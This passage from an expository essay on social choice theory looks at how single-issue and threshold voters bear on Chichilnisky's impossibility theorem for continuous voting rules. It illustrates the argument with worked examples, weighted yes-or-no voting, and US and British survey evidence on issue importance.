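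Eva behaves as a single-issue voter only when the candidates differ on schools. If two candidates promise schools the same amount, Ben has no reason to vote, but Eva votes for the one who promises more for roads. Recording her at 0° omits this preference. If all residents were like her and the city recorded them all at 0°, its social preference would rank the two candidates' policies equally, even though every resident prefers the same one.

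Eva's ranking lies outside the smooth model, but an electorate of people like her can face the same impossibility. Suppose each resident has a main direction, which can be any angle, and breaks ties in favour of the direction 90° anticlockwise from it. No utility function represents such a ranking, so it has no gradient. If two rankings count as close when their main directions are close, the rankings form a circle, and no rule for them is continuous, anonymous and unanimous.

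### Caring only about a threshold

Farid's utility is 1 when s is at least 60 and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is zero everywhere except on the line s = 60, where the function jumps and has no gradient. Chichilnisky's 1982 version does not cover him, because it allows the gradient to vanish only on a set of measure zero, and his vanishes almost everywhere. If the city spends $50 million on schools, no small change to its budget makes any difference to him.

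An obvious repair is to replace the jump with a steep but smooth rise. The function

1/(1 + e^(−k(s − 60)))

climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around s = 60, and it climbs more steeply the larger k is. But it always increases with s, so it ranks policies exactly as Ben does, and its arrow is at 0° everywhere. With k = 1, raising the school budget from $50 million to $70 million adds 0.9999 to utility, while a further $20 million adds less than 0.0001. Normalising the gradient discards this difference, which is the only thing that made the function resemble Farid's preference. As k grows, the utility functions tend to his, but their ranking stays the same as Ben's.

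Suppose Farid also cares slightly about roads, so we add 0.001r to the smooth function. The whole road budget then adds at most 0.1, compared with nearly 1 for passing the threshold. Far from the threshold, only roads make a noticeable difference, so his arrow is close to 90°. His arrow turns almost to 0° as the school budget approaches $60 million, then turns back past the threshold. The table shows how this turn sharpens as k grows.

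| k | Arrow at the threshold | Distance from the threshold where the arrow is at 45° | Speed of turning there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23° | $6.9 million | 29° per million |
| 10 | 0.023° | $0.92 million | 286° per million |
| 100 | 0.0023° | $0.12 million | 2,865° per million |

For each k in the table, the gradient never vanishes and the arrow varies smoothly, so the preference satisfies the model's assumptions. The limiting preference does not, because its arrow is at 90° everywhere except on the threshold line. Someone who looked only at the arrows would probably conclude that Farid was a roads voter.

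The usual distance between preferences, which compares arrows at the policy where they differ most, also gives odd results for threshold voters. Suppose k is 100, Farid's threshold is $60 million and his neighbour's is $61 million. When the school budget is $60 million, Farid's arrow is almost at 0° and his neighbour's is almost at 90°, so the distance between their preferences is about 1.41. The distance would be the same if the neighbour's threshold were $80 million. A continuous rule may therefore respond as strongly to a $1 million difference in thresholds as to a $20 million one.

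Admitting voters like Eva and Farid does not remove the impossibility if residents may still have any linear preference. Single-issue voting can avoid the theorem only if it shrinks the set of permitted preferences.

### All voters on the axes

If everyone votes on schools alone, as Ben does, the only possible arrows are 0° and 180°, just as in a city that sets only a school budget. Majority rule with a fixed tie-break therefore meets all three conditions, even though this city also sets a road budget.

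If some residents vote only on schools and others only on roads, there are four possible arrows, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The closest pairs are 1.41 apart, so the set of arrows is discrete and every voting rule is continuous. The city could adopt the most popular arrow, again with a fixed tie-break. If the social preference doesn't have to be single-issue, the city could also add the arrows and accept a result between the axes.

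The theorem's conditions do little to separate good rules from bad ones in this setting. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites give a rule that works for any finite set, though they question whether it is of any interest to social choice. The group numbers the possible choices and adopts the highest-numbered one that somebody chose. Like the rule that picks the largest angle, this rule can let one resident prevail over everyone else.

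Fang's model of rankings with ties allows threshold voters, whom the smooth model excludes. A threshold voter divides candidates into acceptable and unacceptable, and is indifferent within each group, so the ranking has only two levels. These two-level rankings are the corner points of Fang's construction. Adding a tie to any of them produces total indifference, which the model leaves out, so no two corner points are connected unless the set also contains more detailed rankings. If all voters are threshold voters, every rule satisfies face-monotonicity, the condition that replaces continuity. The rule that adopts the most common ranking, with a fixed tie-break, then also meets all of Fang's other conditions.

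### Voters near the axes

Few people can be so devoted to one issue that their arrows lie exactly on an axis. Suppose instead that each resident's arrow is within some angle w of the nearest axis, where w is less than 45°. The permitted arrows then form four separate arcs, centred on 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

By a version of the contractibility theorem that Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites quote, such a set has a suitable rule for every number of voters exactly when each of its connected pieces is contractible. If all residents agree on an arrow in the eastern arc, the result is that arrow. They can then move gradually to any other profile within the arc, and under a continuous rule the result cannot jump to another arc. A rule for the whole set therefore contains a rule for each piece, so each piece must be contractible.

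An arc is contractible, so a rule exists. In one such rule, the city counts the residents in each arc and picks the largest bloc, breaking ties by a fixed order. It then averages that bloc's angles, measured from the bloc's axis.

1. The rule is anonymous, because the size of a bloc and its average do not depend on who belongs to it.
2. It is unanimous, because residents who share an arrow all belong to the same bloc and their average is that arrow.
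3. It is continuous, because a small enough change leaves everyone in the same bloc, and the average then moves no further than the arrow that moves most.

The rule also satisfies the Pareto condition. If a policy change pleases everyone, it pleases everyone in the largest bloc. It therefore also agrees with the bloc's average, because the members' arrows lie on an arc of less than 90° and the average lies between them.

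These voters can care about other issues too. In the two-issue case, a voter whose arrow is less than 45° from an axis simply cares more about one issue than the other. Ana, whose arrow is at about 53°, belongs to the northern bloc even though she values a dollar for schools three-quarters as much as a dollar for roads. The table gives illustrative values for different limits.

| Greatest angle from an axis | Greatest value of a dollar for the lesser issue, in terms of the main one | Gap between neighbouring blocs |
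|---|---|---|
| 5° | 9 cents | 80° |
| 20° | 36 cents | 50° |
| 40° | 84 cents | 10° |
| 44° | 97 cents | 2° |

The gap determines how much measurement error the rule can tolerate. If the gap is 2°, small errors in a questionnaire can put people in the wrong bloc.

At 45° the four arcs meet and form the whole circle, so the impossibility returns. Suppose that of 100 residents, 40 are at 0°, one is at 44.9°, 40 are at 180° and 19 are at 90°. The eastern bloc has 41 members and its average is 1.1°. If the resident at 44.9° moves by 0.2° to 45.1°, she joins the northern bloc, and east and west tie at 40 each. If ties favour west, the city's arrow moves from 1.1° to 180°, and the city cuts the school budget instead of raising it.

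Excluding only the four exact diagonals would separate the blocs again and make the rule formally continuous. But its margin for error would shrink to zero near each diagonal, as it did when only due west was excluded.

With three issues, the permitted directions form six round caps on the sphere. The caps are separate as long as every resident is less than 45° from an axis, and the same rule then works if the city replaces the average angle with the normalised sum within the largest bloc. At 45° neighbouring caps touch and form a connected network. The network has holes around the eight directions that give all three issues equal weight, which are 54.7° from the nearest axis, and a loop around such a hole cannot shrink to a point within the network. The impossibility therefore returns before every direction is allowed.

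Even when the blocs are well separated, the largest-bloc rule can divide people who nearly agree. Suppose everyone is within 40° of an axis. Of 100 residents, 40 are at 180°, 35 are at 40° and 25 are at 50°. The other 60 residents want more money for both services and their arrows are at most 10° apart, but the rule places them in two blocs. The western bloc therefore wins, and the city cuts school funding. The normalised sum would give 86°, which means mainly more money for roads.

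### Opposed voters on a half circle

The blocs form a circle only if residents fill all four gaps between them. If residents fill only three, the result is a long arc. An arc is contractible, so a voting rule can meet all of the theorem's conditions even in some electorates with complete opposition.

Suppose residents may want to spend more or less on schools, but nobody wants to cut spending on roads. Their arrows lie on the half circle from 0° (more for schools) through 90° (more for roads) to 180° (less for schools). Ben at 0° and Carla at 180° disagree as much as two people can. Yet averaging the angles on this half circle is continuous, anonymous and unanimous, and it satisfies the Pareto condition. A small error in any resident's arrow has only a small effect, because there is no gap between 0° and 180° for the arrow to jump across.

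The normalised sum fails for Ben and Carla because their arrows cancel. On the half circle, we can make the rule continuous by setting the result to 90° whenever equal numbers of residents are at 0° and 180° and nobody is in between. This works because when residents near the two ends move slightly inwards, their arrows gain a small northward component while the east–west components still cancel almost exactly, so their sum points close to 90°. On the full circle, the same residents could also move southwards, so no single value would make the rule continuous.

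Following Heal, *Intersecting families of sets and the topology of cones in economics* describes a space without holes as a "limit on social diversity." Here, the only limit is that no one wants to cut roads.

A continuous rule may still give an odd result. If 60 residents are at 0° and 40 are at 180°, the average angle is 72°, so the city spends mainly on roads, which none of them cares about. The median angle is 0°, as a majority wants, and the median is also continuous, anonymous and unanimous on the half circle. The repaired sum gives 0° too, but it is more sensitive to error. With 51 residents at 0° and 49 at 180°, it gives 0°. If errors in the questionnaire shift every arrow 1° towards the north, the result moves to 41°, because 100 small errors in the same direction add up to almost as much as the majority of two.

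### How often opposed blocs cancel

Exact cancellation has probability zero if opinion is spread continuously around the circle and voters' arrows are independent. It can have positive probability if voters form blocs on the axes. Suppose, for example, that each of 100 voters independently has an equal chance of being at 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The arrows cancel exactly when the eastern and western blocs are equal in size and the northern and southern blocs are also equal.

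We can find the probability by replacing each voter's arrow with two coin tosses. The first coin shows heads for east or north and tails for west or south. The second shows heads for east or south and tails for west or north. Each arrow corresponds to one of the four equally likely combinations, so the two coins are independent. The arrows cancel exactly when each coin shows 50 heads among the 100 voters. If the first coin does, east and north together have as many voters as west and south, and if the second does, east and south together have as many as west and north. Both equalities hold only if east equals west and north equals south. The probability is therefore

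(C(100, 50)/2¹⁰⁰)² ≈ 0.0796² ≈ 0.0063,

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 voters from 100. This is about one election in 158.

If all 100 voters cared only about schools, one coin toss could represent each voter, and the probability of exact cancellation would be 0.08, or about one in 13. With three issues and six equally likely arrows, it is about one in 1,500. The probability also falls as the electorate grows, to about one in 15,700 for 10,000 voters in four blocs. Exact cancellation is impossible with an odd number of voters.

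The chance of cancellation depends heavily on the assumption that the blocs are equal. If 30% of voters want more for schools, 20% want less, and the rest are evenly divided over roads, the chance is about 0.0023 for 100 voters, by a normal approximation, and negligible for 10,000.

Single-issue voting makes exact ties more common in the normalised sum, but it also removes the formal obstacle to resolving them. When only four arrows are possible, any fixed tie-breaking rule is continuous.

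### Which ballots a rule must accept

A city might know from experience that nearly all its residents are close to an axis. A defender of the theorem can answer that a voting rule must deal with every ballot the city permits, including unexpected ones. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites require a rule to give a result for every list of choices because each person is free to choose anything in the set. Baigent and Huang similarly include among the field's central claims that a procedure should not rule out any preference for any individual. Fang, however, notes that unrestricted preferences are rare in practice, which is why theorists study restricted sets.

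The reply is correct about what the city must do when an unexpected ballot arrives. Suppose the largest-bloc rule covers arrows within 40° of an axis and a resident submits 45°. The city could reject her ballot, but that would disenfranchise her for caring equally about two issues. If it instead assigns her and everyone else between the arcs to neighbouring blocs, the rule covers the whole circle. The rule is still anonymous and unanimous, so by Chichilnisky's theorem it must jump somewhere. It jumps when a resident's arrow crosses a diagonal and changes which bloc is largest.

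Experience of how people vote can still indicate how likely such a jump is. If hardly anyone is near a diagonal and one bloc is usually well ahead, small errors will seldom change the result. The theorem still holds, however, because it doesn't depend on how likely jumps are.

The city could also restrict the ballots, with a form that asks each resident to name one service and tick "more" or "less". Continuity then excludes no voting rule, but, as with the choice of mayor, there is still a jump, which now occurs when a resident near 45° decides what to tick.

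### Yes-or-no issues with personal weights

Many public decisions are yes-or-no choices, with no direction or amount to choose. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) studies votes on several such issues when people disagree about which ones matter. Each voter takes a side on every issue and divides a total weight of 1 among the issues. She supports a package of decisions if the issues on which she agrees with it carry more than half of her weight, and opposes it if they carry less than half.

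In this model, a single-issue voter supports a package exactly when it agrees with her on her main issue. Her other views cannot outweigh that issue, which is the case whenever it has more than half of her total weight. With two issues, this is equivalent to being less than 45° from an axis. With more issues, it is stricter than the 45° condition. For example, a resident who weighs three issues in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2 is about 43° from the axis of her main issue, but the other two together can outweigh it because it has only three-sevenths of her weight.

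With an odd number of voters, a majority vote on each issue meets all three of Chichilnisky's conditions, but single-issue voters can then reject the combined result. One of the constructions of Baharav and colleagues has 19 voters, and we can illustrate it with proposals for a school, a road and a park:

| Voters | School | Road | Park | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
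| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Each project wins by 14 votes to 5. If the city then asks residents to approve all three together, the package loses by 15 votes to 4, because for each of the 15 single-issue voters, it includes the one project she most wants to stop. Any package with two projects also loses, by 10 votes to 9. A package with only one project passes by 10 votes to 9, and building nothing wins by 15 to 4.

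The conflict remains if votes are weighted by strength of feeling. For each project, the supporters' weights add up to 3.33 and the opponents' to 3, so building everything also wins the weighted vote. Weighting also requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which the ordinal framework avoids.

This happens because voters disagree about how important each issue is. Baharav and colleagues prove that if all voters share the same weights, some package always has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the issue-by-issue majority on more than half of the total weight. With even two different sets of weights, this no longer holds. Suppose five residents want both a school and a road and put 96% of their weight on the school. Another six want the road but not the school, and put two-thirds of their weight on the school. The weighted vote favours the school by 4.8 to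 4, and everyone wants the road. But six of the 11 residents will reject any package that includes the school, and on average residents give the school 80% of their weight. Baharav and colleagues bring this average as close to 100% as they like by making the main issue more and more important.

They also show that a package of majority decisions cannot lose to its exact opposite if the winning sides hold at least three-quarters of the weight, averaged over the issues according to their importance to voters. In the example with 19 voters, the winning sides hold only about 53%.

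## Evidence on single-issue voting in real electorates

A suitable voting rule exists if voters form separate blocs near the axes, but not if they fill the whole circle. Where a real electorate falls between these cases depends on how much weight people give each issue, whether opposing camps both treat the same issue as decisive, and whether other voters lie between the blocs. It also matters whether support for a candidate falls gradually as policies move away from a voter's view or drops suddenly at a cut-off. Much of the survey evidence concerns abortion in the United States.

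### Voters who say one issue decides their vote

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans in every presidential election cycle since 1992 how abortion might affect their vote for major offices. The table shows registered voters' answers from Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2024). The last row is based on telephone interviews with 929 registered voters and has a margin of error of 4 percentage points.

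| Year | Would only vote for a candidate who shares their views | One of many important factors | Not a major issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 13% | 46% | 36% |
| 2004 (May) | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| 2012 | 17% | 45% | 34% |
| 2020 | 24% | 50% | 25% |
| 2023 | 28% | 56% | 14% |
| 2024 | 32% | 45% | 19% |

Gallup's published results for May 2026 do not include this question.

*Record Share of U.S. Electorate Is Pro-Choice and Voting on It* (Brenan and Saad, 2024) reports that 40% of pro-choice voters and 22% of pro-life voters say they would vote only for a candidate who shares their view on abortion. These groups make up 23% and 8% of all registered voters. If their arrows were exactly opposite and cancelled one for one, about 150 of every 1,000 voters would remain on the pro-choice side, far too many for one person to change which side is larger. The groups used to be closer in size. Before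 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, neither had exceeded 13% of voters. In 2020, Gallup found that pro-life voters were more likely than pro-choice voters to insist on a candidate who agreed with them.

The first answer describes a cut-off, but a voter who gives it may still care about other issues. She can use taxes to choose between two candidates who share her view, much as Eva uses roads to break a tie, and she may stay at home if neither candidate shares it. To draw her arrow, we would also need to know whether she would accept a slightly less favourable abortion law in return for a large tax cut, which the answer doesn't show.

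In *Abortion Views in All 50 States*, from the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), 36% of Americans said in 2023 that they would only vote for a candidate who shared their views on abortion, up from 21% in 2018. Gallup's 2023 figure for all adults was lower, at 28%.

### Stated importance and actual votes

The importance people give an issue can change quickly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Abortion likely won't motivate voters in 2026*, PRRI found that the share of Democrats who called abortion critical to their choice of candidate fell from 55% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. Opinions about abortion itself hardly changed. In PRRI's *2025 American Values Atlas Reproductive Rights Module Wave 1-4* (2026), 61% of all adults wanted abortion legal in all or most cases, compared with 63% a year earlier. In the model, a voter's arrow turns when she gives an issue less weight, even if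 she still wants the same policy on it.

The 2026 midterm elections fit this pattern. In July, the health policy organisation KFF found that 40% of Democratic voters thought it extremely important for candidates to discuss abortion policy, compared with 22% of independents and 20% of Republicans. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities by late October. After the election, KFF's *Abortion Recedes as a Motivator for Democratic Voters* (2026) concluded that abortion had mattered less in decisions to turn out than in past elections. Abortion rights still drew broad support in most states that voted on them directly.

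Even when people describe their priorities accurately, their votes may not reveal them. In 2024, 52% of Democratic voters said they would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on abortion. Brenan and Saad doubted that this would change whom Democrats voted for, because candidates generally take their party's position on the issue. A Democrat who votes on abortion alone therefore usually chooses the same candidate as one who weighs ten issues.

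People may also misjudge their own priorities. In *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019) argue that people are poor judges of the weight they give each issue and tend to name whatever has recently received attention. They cite an experiment by Leeper and Robison in which self-reported importance did not predict choices between candidates. If that finding holds generally, the 32% in Gallup's survey measures how strongly people feel about abortion more than how they would trade it against other issues.

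### An experiment with hypothetical candidates

Hanretty and colleagues instead estimated the importance of issues from people's choices between candidates. In January 2018, the polling company YouGov surveyed 6,070 people in Britain for the study. For each of seven issues drawn at random from a list of 34, respondents chose the policy they preferred from five logically ordered options. They then made three choices, each between two imaginary candidates who differed only in their positions on three of those seven issues. The researchers drew the candidates' positions at random, so the issues were not bundled together as they are in party platforms.

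Their model places the five policies for each issue on a line. The further a candidate's policy is from the one a voter prefers, the less utility the voter gets from that candidate, and losses on different issues add up. If ψ₁ to ψ₅ are the positions of the policies and π₁ to π₅ are the shares of the public that prefer them, the importance of the issue is

χ = Σⱼ Σₖ πⱼπₖ|ψⱼ − ψₖ|.

Each issue's score is the average loss when a candidate adopts the position of one randomly chosen member of the public and a second randomly chosen member judges it. The death penalty scored highest, at 0.85, although Britain had abolished it for murder in 1969 and the main parties did not discuss it. Britain's relationship with the European Union scored 0.84, and international trade scored lowest, at 0.30.

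An issue can score low even if people care about it a great deal. Respondents heavily penalised candidates whose positions on private provision in the National Health Service were far from their own, but the issue ranked only 23rd. Almost 80% wanted little or no private involvement and less than 5% wanted partial or full privatisation, so there was little disagreement to raise its score. On the European Union, by contrast, large groups held positions far apart.

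The estimates also show how strongly a typical disagreement affects a voter's choice. The table illustrates this with two candidates who differ on one issue, the first of whom shares the voter's exact position.

| Second candidate's distance from the voter | Choose the first | Choose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, the average for international trade | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| 0.85, the average for the death penalty | 50% | 14% | 36% |
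| 1.70, twice as far | 70% | 7% | 24% |

The model assumes a smooth response, but Hanretty and colleagues also fitted one that did not assume voters prefer nearby positions. On average, support still fell as candidates moved further from the respondent in either direction.

This gradual decline could also come from cut-offs. Suppose a quarter of voters reject any candidate who differs from them at all, a quarter accept one step of disagreement, a quarter accept two steps and the rest accept three. Support then falls by 25 points with each step, up to four, even though every voter switches suddenly from acceptance to rejection. Researchers would have to observe many choices by each person to tell cut-offs from trade-offs, and each respondent here made only three.

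Averages also don't show whether individuals concentrate on one issue. If half of a city's voters care only about schools and the other half only about roads, the average weights are the same as if everyone cared equally about both. In the British results, the death penalty accounts for about 5% of the combined importance of all 34 issues, but it could be the only issue that matters to some people. The experiment was unlikely to detect them, because each issue had only a 3 in 34 chance of appearing in a respondent's choices between candidates.

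Hanretty and colleagues point out that some earlier experiments could also miss single-issue voting because they measured only the average effect of a candidate's position on support. If everyone votes on one issue and the public is evenly split on it, a candidate who takes either side gains as many votes as they lose, so the average effect is zero even though the issue decides every vote.

### Issue publics and the distance from an axis

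The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of an issue public, a group of voters with settled attitudes about a particular topic. In *Issue Publics*, Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) developed a new way to identify these groups and concluded that they exist but are smaller and more narrowly focused than earlier research had assumed. If they are right, an electorate probably contains many small clusters with different priorities instead of a few large blocs.

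*Municipal Issue Publics*, by Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux, reports similar evidence from city politics. It uses a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 Canadians, 45% of whom named a municipal issue they cared deeply about. The paper identifies 32 issue publics, or groups of people who care about the same issue, on subjects ranging from housing and policing to snow removal. If everyone who named an issue belonged to exactly one group, the average group would contain only about 1.4% of respondents.

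A resident can care deeply about snow removal and still not be close to the snow-removal axis. Suppose she weighs 32 issues and gives snow removal five times as much weight as each of the others. Her arrow is still 48° from the axis, because the 31 smaller weights add up. To come within 45°, she would have to give snow removal about 5.6 times as much weight as each other issue. In the yes-or-no model of Baharav and colleagues, the main issue must outweigh all the others together, so the ratio would have to be more than 31.

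These angles also depend on the units along each axis. Ana's utility function, 3s + 4r, puts her arrow at 53° when both budgets are in millions of dollars. If the city records road spending in tens of millions, her function becomes 3s + 40r and her arrow moves to 86°, so she looks like a roads voter. Budgets have a natural common unit, but abortion law and tax rates do not. One solution is to scale each issue by how much people disagree about it, as Hanretty and colleagues do when they calculate importance.

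The choice of units does not affect Chichilnisky's theorem. Stretching an axis turns the arrows that lie between the axes, but it keeps opposite arrows opposite and cannot create or remove a gap in the circle. The units do affect which voters are within 45° of an axis, so researchers who claimed to find such clusters in a survey would have to justify their units.

### Moderate opinions and mixed priorities

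Many people hold moderate views on abortion. The two surveys in the table asked about its legality in slightly different ways.

| Position | Gallup, May 2026 | PRRI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 33% | 25% |
| Legal in most cases | 15% | 36% |
| Legal in only a few cases (Gallup) or illegal in most (PRRI) | 32% | 28% |
| Illegal in all cases | 17% | 8% |

Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) draws on 1,001 interviews and PRRI on 22,111 responses. The middle positions account for 47% of answers in Gallup's survey and 64% in PRRI's. Some of the difference may be due to question format, since Gallup offers three options and then asks people who choose the middle one a follow-up, while PRRI offers all four options at once.

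Gallup's survey found an almost even split on abortion. In *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, Hogenboom-Jones reports that 48% of respondents support legal abortion in all or most cases, while 49% support tighter limits or a complete ban. The split follows party lines, with 75% of Democrats but only 15% of Republicans supporting legal abortion in all or most cases.

A voter with a moderate position on abortion, such as wanting it to be legal in most cases, may still decide her vote on that issue alone. Her ideal policy then lies partway along the abortion axis, but any change she wants is still along that axis, not in a direction between it and another. The gaps between single-issue blocs fill only if some voters weigh abortion against something else.

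Gallup's question about voting is more relevant here. In 2024, 45% of registered voters called abortion one of many important factors, while 32% said they would only vote for a candidate who shared their view on it. This suggests that many voters have mixed priorities. But the first answer covers everything from a dominant concern to a minor one, so we cannot use it to determine how close these voters' arrows come to 45°, or whether any gap remains.

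### Dimensions and shape

Chichilnisky's theorem would not apply if people's views on every issue lined up on a single left-right scale. Hanretty and colleagues cite studies finding that people's opinions are fairly stable but often idiosyncratic, instead of following a few broad ideological divisions. Their own survey separates disputes between social liberals and conservatives from economic disputes between left and right, which also suggests more than one dimension.

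Ranked ballots can provide a lower limit on the number of dimensions. Electowiki's *Limitations of spatial models of voting* explains the method for voters who rank candidates by distance from their own position. With six candidates on a plane, each of the 15 pairs has a dividing line, and voters prefer the candidate on their side of it. Fifteen lines can divide a plane into at most 121 regions. But the three lines for any three candidates meet at a point, which removes one region for each of the 20 sets of three. Voters can therefore produce at most 101 of the 720 possible rankings. If they submit 250 different rankings, they must be using at least three dimensions, unless some of the ballots contain mistakes.

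The limit is much lower for linear preferences on two issues. As an arrow makes one full turn, each of the 15 pairs changes order twice, so at most 30 rankings are possible.

An arc and a circle both have one dimension, but only the circle has a hole, so the number of dimensions is not enough to determine whether a preference set has one. None of these surveys and experiments measured the shape of an electorate's preference set. To do so, researchers would have to estimate the direction of change each person prefers, including the weight they give every issue, with errors smaller than the gaps they hoped to find. The preprint *Measuring Individual-level Issue Importance with Repeated Binary-choice Questions* proposes estimating these weights by repeatedly asking people which of two issues matters more. The weights would supply some of the missing information, but the method relies on people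 to judge their own priorities.

Even precise estimates could not prove that a gap is empty. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen residents has an arrow in a particular range, the 95% upper limit on the share who do is about 0.3%, or 3,000 people in a city of a million.
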